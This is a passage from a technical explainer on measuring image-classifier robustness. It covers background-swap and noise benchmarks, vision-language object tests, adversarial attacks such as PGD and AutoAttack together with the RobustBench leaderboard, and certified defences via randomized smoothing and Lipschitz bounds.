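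The most quoted result, from the published abstract by Xiao and colleagues, is that models misclassified up to 88% of images when the backgrounds were chosen to cause errors (the preprint has 87.5%). This is a worst-case figure, like accuracy under attack, because it counts every object for which a search found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. One insect background made a ResNet-50 predict "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. With randomly chosen backgrounds, a ResNet-50 trained on the same nine classes still got 75.6% right, so the 88% doesn't mean that models fail on 88% of unusual scenes.

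More accurate networks also tended to depend less on the background. Their accuracy on backgrounds alone rose, but their accuracy on objects placed on the wrong background rose faster, so the gap narrowed. But two networks with higher ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 had larger gaps, of 7.8 and 8.7 points.

Xiao and colleagues also report that a network trained on the original photographs needed the background for about 35% of the test images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the background was replaced with one from a random class. The true share is probably lower, because this count includes failures caused by the editing itself. The same network's accuracy fell 12 points even when the new background came from the right class.

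Researchers still use ImageNet-9. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), which presents a method for training vision-language models, reports that several such methods performed about equally well on ordinary images but differed when the background changed. The paper measures the drop in performance from the original photographs, so the drop includes the effect of damage caused by editing the images.

### Waterbirds: a correlation of known strength

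ImageNet-9 tests whatever associations a network has picked up from ordinary photographs. In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues set the strength of the association themselves. They put 95% of the training waterbirds on an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in a bamboo or broadleaf forest. These make up the two majority groups, and the remaining 5% of each kind of bird make up the two minority groups. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group $g$:

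$$\min_{g}\ P\big(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\in g\big)$$

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half are on land, because otherwise the minority groups would contain too few pictures for a reliable score. But Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting the groups by their share of the training set, so the average reflects very little of the performance on minority groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so if a network's accuracy on them fell from 60% to 0%, its average accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points.

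Their training experiments show how much average and worst-group accuracy can differ. The ordinary network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy had trained for 300 passes through the data and classified every training image correctly. After one pass, a similar network's average accuracy was only 3.5 points lower, at 93.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% because it had learned to classify little besides the background.

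To measure worst-group accuracy, a tester must know the misleading feature in advance and label every test image for it. The score also depends on which birds are in the smallest group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in that group, and worst-group accuracy fell notably for most of the training methods it compared. It also tested on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, because some of the original labels are wrong.

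### Adding noise to the object or the background

Another approach leaves the object in place and adds noise to one part of the picture. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes matching those of CIFAR-10. Paid workers outlined the object in each photograph. The researchers then added Gaussian noise either inside or outside the outline, at seven strengths.

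Let $a_{fg}$ be a model's accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The numerator of RFS is positive if noise on the object does more harm than noise on the background, and negative if it does less. The denominator is the largest difference possible between two accuracies with the same average, so the score runs from −1 to 1. Dividing by it corrects for differences in how well models resist noise overall. If a model has 80% accuracy with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70%. The most unequal pair with that average is 100% and 40%, a difference of 60 points, so the model's RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A more noise-resistant model with 95% and 75% has the same 20-point difference,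 but its largest possible difference is 30 points, so its RFS is 0.67.

Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but this varied greatly by class. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm, and the regions that most influenced the models included water and coastline. ResNets trained to match images with captions, or to recognise altered copies of the same image, had lower scores than ordinary ResNets, and adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest.

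Salient ImageNet extends the approach to spurious features other than the background. Singla and Feizi's first version covered 232 ImageNet classes. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended it to all 1,000 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. For each class, they took the five internal features of an adversarially trained network that best predicted the class, and made heatmaps showing where each was active. Five workers then judged whether the highlighted content was part of the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, they classed 4,370 of the 5,000 features as core and 630 as spurious. For 15 classes, all five were spurious. Whether content is core or spurious depends on the class. Mountains, for example, are core for "volcano" but spurious for "marmot".

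Singla and colleagues compared 42 models with the same formula, using each model's accuracy with noise outside the core regions and with noise inside them. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41, and transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, averaged 0.23. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of reliance. Two convolutional networks with clean accuracies less than half a point apart differed by 9.2 points when noise covered everything outside the core regions.

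How transformers compare with convolutional networks depends on the strength of the noise. Singla and colleagues used one strength, a standard deviation of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The strengths in RIVAL10 ranged from 0.12 to 0.82. There, transformers sometimes scored lower than ResNets under weak noise, but their scores rose as the noise got stronger, while those of ResNets hardly changed.

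Singla and colleagues reason that if noise in a region lowers accuracy, the model must be using that region. This assumes that noise in one place doesn't disturb how the network processes the rest of the picture. An experiment by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues suggests that this assumption can fail. They turned the backgrounds grey and retrained only each network's final layer on the altered pictures. The transformers could still classify the objects well, but the ResNets could not, although the objects hadn't changed. A ResNet may therefore score low because a strange background disrupts its processing, not because it uses the background to classify the object.

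### ObjectNet: real photographs with several changes at once

Using real photographs avoids the problems of editing. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The resulting 50,000 images cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On these shared classes, ImageNet-trained networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

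The background accounts for only part of that drop, because rotation and viewpoint also change and the pictures are more cluttered than ImageNet's. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images from the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. This raised accuracy by 10 to 15 points over the published results, and by 20 to 30 points when Borji ran both versions with the same code. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%. Cropping removes background, but it also makes the object larger and removes other objects that the network might have named instead, so the gain doesn't measure reliance on the background alone. Borji also found that many of the images are hard for people.

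ObjectNet is a good test of whether a classifier will work in someone's home, but a model's score can't show whether the background, the angle or the clutter caused its mistakes.

### ImageNet-BG and the damage from cutting out

Critics of cut-and-paste tests argue that a model may fail because the object is badly cut out. According to *XIMAGENET-12* (2023), ImageNet-9's rough outlines lead to "some misleading conclusions". The background gap largely cancels this effect, but only if poor cut-outs reduce accuracy equally on same-class and random-class backgrounds. The reduction may differ, for example if a half-missing bird is recognisable at sea but not in a street.

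In *ImageNet-BG*, Piekarek and Szyc (2025) provide evidence on how much cutting out objects matters. They took objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, and pasted them onto real backgrounds, such as scenes from the SUN397 collection, and abstract ones, such as plain white, plain black and random noise. The set has 434,121 images. They also rated how well each class transfers to new backgrounds, based on the cut-outs' detail, cropping and size, and on how distinctive the object is without its surroundings.

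The table gives the loss of accuracy in points, compared with the unaltered photographs, for five of the 13 models that Piekarek and Szyc tested.

| Model | Real backgrounds, all classes | Real backgrounds, best-rated classes | Abstract backgrounds, best-rated classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.4 | 22.4 | 14.3 |
| MobileNet V3 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 8.2 |
| ViT-L | 18.0 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 6.1 |
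| ConvNeXt-L | 9.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |

ConvNeXt-L was the most robust model, losing 6.4 points on real backgrounds in the main result, which covers the classes with the two highest ratings. Its loss with only the best-rated classes is about half its loss with all classes, so a good part of the drop in such tests comes from objects that were cut out poorly. The models keep almost the same order, however, so poor cutting distorts the size of the drop more than the ranking.

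The abstract backgrounds can serve as a rough control, since the cut-outs are the same but there is no misleading scene. Accuracy drops more with a real scene than with an abstract background, by 3.3 points for ConvNeXt-L, 6.1 for ViT-L and 10.8 for MobileNet V3. ImageNet-BG has no same-class backgrounds, so these figures can't be compared with the background gap from ImageNet-9.

Average accuracy across the models fell steeply for some classes, from 98% to 10% for maypoles and from 74% to 0.4% for neck braces. A person might not recognise a neck brace without a neck either, because it looks like a padded ring. Accuracy rose for other classes, such as loudspeakers (from 62% to 80%), probably because the original photographs of these objects contain other things that a model could name instead.

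### Objects at the wrong scale

Pasting can also produce objects of impossible size. An insect photographed from close up fills the frame, so it looks as big as a tree when pasted onto a picture of a forest. The same-class control is less helpful here because photographs of insects are mostly close-ups, so a same-class background usually fits the insect's size, while a random one often does not. Part of the background gap may therefore reflect a mismatch in scale.

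Object size is also a clue to the class. Xiao and colleagues found that a network trained on objects against black backgrounds got about 23% of the background-only images right, twice the rate of guessing. It could apparently use the size and shape of the filled rectangle. This inflates background-only scores but has little effect on the gap, because both image sets used to calculate the gap contain the whole object.

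The mismatch in scale is acceptable if the test is meant to detect reliance on context. A person would still recognise an insect the size of a tree, so a model that doesn't is relying on context. But a developer who uses the test to predict errors in real use will overestimate them, because such scenes don't occur. Real photographs like ObjectNet's avoid this problem.

Backgrounds can also be generated. *ObjectCompose* (2024) uses a diffusion model, a program that creates images from text, to draw a new scene around the original object while following its outline. This should avoid pasted edges. But an image generator has learned which objects and scenes go together, so it may add the same kind of clue that Xiao and colleagues avoided by filling holes with plain strips.

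### Vision-language models

Testers can check whether vision-language models overlook objects that don't fit the scene or report objects that would fit but aren't there. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models for both mistakes. In a small experiment, they took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field. They then kept the pictures and the correct answers but asked about objects that made the scene misleading, such as a large vehicle beside the field. On the original questions, four models had F1 scores of 96 to 100. F1 accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. On the new questions, the same models scored 58 to 61. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, fell from 100 to 61.

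A drop of 40 points is too large to be chance, even with only 50 questions. But the new questions were about different objects, which may also have been smaller or harder to see. The full benchmark, with 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, has the same problem, because the objects that are present come from the smaller half of those in each picture. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6. These scores show that the models make mistakes on small objects in unlikely places, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the place.

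*SpurLens* (2025) measured how often models mentioned an absent object in free-form descriptions of pictures. In one test, they did so for 8.8% of pictures with strong spurious cues for the object and 1.4% of pictures with weak ones. The object was absent from both sets, so its size can't explain the difference.

### Is it an error to use the background?

A small background gap is good only if the model should ignore the background, and some of the people who built these tests doubt that it always should. Singla and colleagues give the example of a burning matchstick, whose flame may be bright enough to hide the match but is good evidence that a match is there. Xiao and colleagues note that the background may be necessary when an object is blurred. Borji adds that people are good at discarding context when it misleads them.

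The background should matter more when the object is hard to see. Suppose the visible shape of a gull favours "bird" over "vehicle" by 1,000 to 1, and the street around it favours "vehicle" by 20 to 1. If the two clues are independent for a given class, the ratios multiply, and "bird" still wins by 50 to 1. In thick fog, the shape might favour "bird" by only 5 to 1, and then "vehicle" wins by 4 to 1, which is wrong but a reasonable guess. Li, Ling and colleagues explain the mistakes of vision-language models in the same way, arguing that the model's expectations about the scene decide the answer when the evidence from the object is weak.

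A classifier that used context sensibly would have a small background gap on clear pictures and a large one on foggy pictures. Most objects in ImageNet-9 are easy for people to recognise, so a large gap there points to a model that gives the background too much weight. A large gap wouldn't point to that fault for LAION-C's covered objects or for the neck brace without a neck.

The background also has to predict the label reliably where the classifier is used. Singla and colleagues cite a network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan. The hospital's identity helped predict pneumonia in X-rays from the same hospitals, but not in X-rays from new ones.

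Ignoring the background also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs. In ImageNet-9, a network trained on random-class backgrounds had almost no background gap, but it classified only 73.2% of the original images correctly, compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the originals. Most of this loss comes from training on edited pictures. Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on same-class backgrounds, which has the same editing damage but can still learn from the background, and it reached only 75.0%. Giving up the background therefore accounts for about two points of the loss. Instead of cutting pictures, Singla and colleagues added noise outside the core regions during training and penalised sensitivity to those areas. Accuracy with noise there rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and clean accuracy did not fall.

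## What does testing with attacks show, and what can it not show?

Tests with fog or swapped backgrounds use the same images for every model, but an attacker has to compute new ones for each network, so accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the network. Most attack tests build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used to both train and test their networks.

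### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The attacker wants the image inside the norm ball with the highest loss. Under an l-infinity budget, the search goes like this:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss. This is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
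4. Project the result back into the ball, by resetting any value that has gone over the budget to the nearest allowed one.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with step size $\alpha$ and with $\Pi$ for the projection onto the ball $x+S$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

Suppose an image has three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. A random start gives 107, 147 and 200. If the signs of the gradient are plus, minus and plus, the step changes these values to 109, 145 and 202. The first pixel is now more than 8 above its original value, so the projection lowers it to 108 and leaves the other two unchanged. Under an l2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is within the budget.

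The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single full-size step. This works well if the loss rises in a straight line across the ball. If the loss curves, many small steps work better because the attacker can correct the direction at each step.

Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, all with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
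|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0 |
| 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2 |
| 1 step, computed on the network itself | 56.1 |
| 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0 |
| 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8 |

The network is the same in every row, so a tester who used only the first attack in the table would have overstated its robustness by at least 40 points. Even the lowest figure is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find images that the network misclassifies and these attacks missed.

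More searching of the same kind may not help much. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the searches ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a stronger set of attacks on a CIFAR-10 network from the same work and measured an accuracy of 44.0%, three points below the reported figure. But the conjecture assumes that gradients guide the search towards higher loss, which is not true for many defences.

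### Defences with uninformative gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine learning conference. None came with a proof of robustness, but all nine had seemed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven of them appeared robust because their gradients gave the attacker little or no guidance.

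Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged, but some flip a digit. This makes the loss flat with sudden jumps, so its gradient is useless. The developers wrote a special attack for this encoding, combined the encoding with adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

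Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards with the real encoding, but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. An attack using this approximate gradient reduced accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47% under the same budget, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the network for a stronger one. When they tested the encoding without adversarial training, accuracy fell from the reported 50% to zero.

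Randomness can also make the gradient unreliable. Another defence resized each image to a random size and added random padding before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size was a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. A third defence, PixelDefend, cleaned each image with a long series of computations before classifying it. Gradients calculated through so many steps tend to become extremely small or extremely large. An attack that used an approximate gradient instead reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

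The new attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. The two defences without this problem were both forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not lower the accuracy reported for either.

They also listed five signs that a gradient may be uninformative:

- One-step attacks do more harm than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradient do more harm than attacks that do.
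- Some images survive even when the attacker has no budget limit. This should be impossible, since the attacker could turn every picture into plain grey.
- Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign from the beginning. Perturbations computed on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' attack, which had full access to the model, reduced it only to 80%.

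Researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still have uninformative gradients. Athalye and colleagues had already expressed this reservation about their list, and recommended an adaptive attack, which is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows exactly how it works.

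### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and the people who test a defence are often its inventors. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without choosing any settings. They first looked for why ordinary PGD fails, and found that one reason was the scale of a network's output.

A network computes a score $z_i$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has this gradient for an image with the correct label $y$:

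$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the right label, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term of the gradient is nearly zero. Suppose the right label has a score of 300 and the other two have scores of 100 and 50. The second label's probability is about $e^{-200}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack's next step leaves the image unchanged. Dividing all the scores by ten would make the gradient nonzero again without changing any predicted label.

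Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale. It divides the lead of the correct label over its closest rival by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example, the loss is −200/250, or −0.8, and scores of 30, 10 and 5 give the same value. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy but 41.2% when it used a version of the new loss.

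They also replaced PGD's fixed step size with one that shrinks during the search. It starts at twice the budget so that the early steps explore the ball widely. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stopped making progress. After halving it, the attack continues from the best point found so far.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two use the improved PGD. One of them uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the new loss and targets nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

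Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks whose output involves no randomness. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, it was within 0.03 points of the reported figure.

The variety of attacks proved important. One network kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack with the new loss. Another kept 32.3% under the best gradient attack but only 20.4% under Square Attack, and this drop is the second warning sign. All four attacks together left it with 18.5%, compared with a reported 52.4%.

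### RobustBench and its current leaders

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard to track real progress, with AutoAttack as the standard test. To enter, a network must generally have nonzero gradients, give the same output every time for the same input, and classify without running an optimisation loop. These rules exclude the main sources of uninformative gradients that Athalye and colleagues had found, but they also exclude any effective defence that uses such methods.

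These are the leading entries, with ordinary networks for comparison:

| Test images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-10, either budget | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62 | 59.68 |
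| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52 | 0.00 |

The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests had an accuracy of 59.5% under the l-infinity budget, and the record has since risen by 14 points. Scores under the l2 budget are higher partly because that budget is smaller. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit of 0.5.

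The RobustBench leaderboard has changed little recently. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same WideResNet-94-16 first for CIFAR-10, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. There may be better networks that nobody has submitted.

In Bunzel's comparison, however, the leaders are networks with MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations inside an already trained network. Their accuracy under AutoAttack alone is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, which for the same two networks is 73.10% and 58.92%. The AutoAttack scores were therefore too high by at least two points on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet.

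Small differences near the top of the leaderboard therefore mean little. The top CIFAR-10 network is 0.6 points ahead of the MeanSparse network, and a new attack on the top network could easily reverse their order. On ImageNet, the top two networks are 0.12 points apart, which is six of the 5,000 test images.

Making a network robust to attack also lowers its clean accuracy. The leaderboard doesn't show this directly because it lists few ordinary networks. Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet networks with the published accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. The robust networks were 8.5 points less accurate on average. For the 41 CIFAR-10 networks with an exact match under the l-infinity budget, the average loss was 7.9 points. These comparisons are approximate because the training methods also differed in other ways.

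### Limits from both sides

For the same network, test images, norm and budget, the true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein give both limits for a network that classifies handwritten digits, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its developers had trained it specifically to make proofs possible. Its clean accuracy is 98.38%, and the other figures are

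$$93.32\%\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ 93.96\%$$

The test set has 10,000 digits. For 9,332 of them, a proof shows that no permitted change can make the network misclassify the digit. The network misclassifies another 604, either unaltered or after an attack. The remaining 64 are undecided.

For each undecided digit, either all four attacks missed an adversarial perturbation, or none exists and the proof method was too coarse to establish this, since such methods often overestimate how far a network's output can move. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the size of the gap. A stronger attack or a tighter proof can settle individual images, and for this network a stronger attack settled many. The developers originally reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, which left a gap of 3.06 points. AutoAttack reduced the gap by 2.42 points, so more than three quarters of it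 came from attacks that were too weak.

For most networks on RobustBench, the leaderboard gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Without a certificate, the lower limit is zero, so the leading CIFAR-10 score shows only that the network's true worst-case accuracy is between 0 and 73.71%.

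## How can robustness be proved, and how much can be proved today?

A certificate raises the proven lower limit on worst-case accuracy above zero. The certified radius is the distance around an image within which the certificate guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

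The most direct way to prove robustness is to calculate whether any permitted change to an image alters a trained network's prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that this problem is NP-complete for common networks. No known method solves every case quickly, and the computation can grow enormously with the number of neurons. Researchers therefore either use a cruder calculation or certify a different classifier that is easier to analyze. Randomized smoothing, the usual choice for large images, does the latter.

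### A majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing starts from any image classifier, which serves as the base classifier $f$. To classify a picture of a gull, the program makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier $g$:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

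The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian, so each pixel value is changed independently by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1). Earlier researchers had proved that a vote over such noisy copies resists small changes, but their guarantees were weaker than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for the l2 norm.

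Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies of the gull picture "bird", with $p$ above one half. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the picture shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. The distribution of shifted copies overlaps the original one, so $f$ still labels many of them "bird". To get a guarantee, we need the lowest share of "bird" labels that could remain for any base classifier that labels a share $p$ of the original copies "bird".

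The worst base classifier has a "bird" region that contains a share $p$ of the old cloud but as little as possible of the new one. At any point $z$, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of the attack, and it is lowest for the points furthest back, in the opposite direction. The worst region therefore takes in points from the back forwards until it holds a share $p$ of the old cloud. This region is a half-space: everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Any other region with the same $p$ must include some points in front of that boundary and leave out some behind it, and swapping them would leave the attacker's picture with fewer votes.

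Along the direction of $\delta$, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The boundary therefore lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ in front of the original picture. Here $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, and the inverse normal $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ lies. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, which leaves "bird" with at least this share of the votes:

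$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Bird" keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, and that gives the certified radius:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the inverse normal is 2.326 and the radius is about 1.16. An attack of length 1.0 leaves "bird" with at least 62.8% of the votes, and one of length 1.16 could reduce its share to half. According to Cohen and colleagues, an l2 budget of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps.

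Nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone. For every perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same share of votes that the perturbation would defeat, namely the half-space. Real networks are rarely that unlucky, so the smoothed classifier usually withstands somewhat more than its certificate promises. A slightly larger radius is possible if the runner-up label's share $p_B$ is also known:

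$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

In practice, most researchers assume that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, which gives the simpler formula.

The formula does not include the number of pixels, even though the noise is much larger than the attack. For an ImageNet photograph and $\sigma=0.5$, the noise typically has an l2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. But the noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and its standard deviation in the direction the attacker chooses is only 0.5.

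Smoothing also differs from training on noisy images alone, which barely protected the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. Smoothing adds noise at prediction time as well, and its guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies of the image but not one run of the base classifier on the clean image.

### From the formula to a certificate

For a neural network, nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps:

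1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw a much larger number $n$ of fresh noisy copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Calculate from this count a lower bound on $p$ that is correct with probability $1-\alpha$. The error rate $\alpha$ is normally 0.001.
4. If the lower bound is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

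The copies in step 2 must be fresh because the winner of the first draw may have won by luck. Counting the same copies again would let that luck affect the bound.

Suppose the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "bird". The observed share is 0.99, but the lower bound is about 0.9865. With $\sigma=0.5$, using the lower bound reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.11.

Now suppose that all 10,000 copies come out as "bird". If the true share were $p$, a unanimous vote would have probability $p^n$. The lower bound is the value at which this probability equals the error rate:

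$$p=\alpha^{1/n}=0.001^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.99931$$

The inverse normal of 0.99931 is about 3.2, so the radius is about 1.6. This is the largest radius any image can get with this noise level and number of copies, even if the base classifier answers "bird" for every possible picture. More copies raise the maximum slowly, to 1.91 with 100,000 and 2.17 with a million. Doubling the noise doubles the maximum, but noisier pictures are harder to classify. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67% with $\sigma=0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

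Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. The full validation set would have taken about 64 days, so Cohen and colleagues certified 500 photographs instead. Classifying a photograph without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the vote was too close to decide the class for 12% of the photographs.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

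A network whose output changes slowly needs no vote. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is an upper limit on how much the network's scores can change per unit of change in the image. If the winning label is far enough ahead, a small change to the image can't close the gap. For the l2 norm, Brau and colleagues give the certified radius as

$$R=\frac{F_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

where $F_y$ is the winning score and the numerator is its lead, or margin, over the closest rival. The $\sqrt2$ covers the case in which the winner falls while the rival rises. If the list of scores moves by a distance $t$, each of the two can move by $t/\sqrt2$, and the lead then shrinks by $\sqrt2\,t$. For scores of 3.0, 1.6 and 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 0.99.

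The program gets the margin from a single run of the network, and the check takes milliseconds per image, as Murray reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Finding a useful value of $L$ is harder. A simple method is to multiply the layers' constants. For a layer that computes weighted sums, the constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. Ten layers that can each double a change give a limit of 1,024, which reduces the radius in the example to about 0.001. The network's true constant is often far lower, because consecutive layers seldom stretch the same change the most.

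Developers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is exactly 1, typically with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. The product of the layers' constants is then 1 however many layers there are. Training still has to produce large margins, and the network can't get them by scaling up its scores, because that would exceed the limit.

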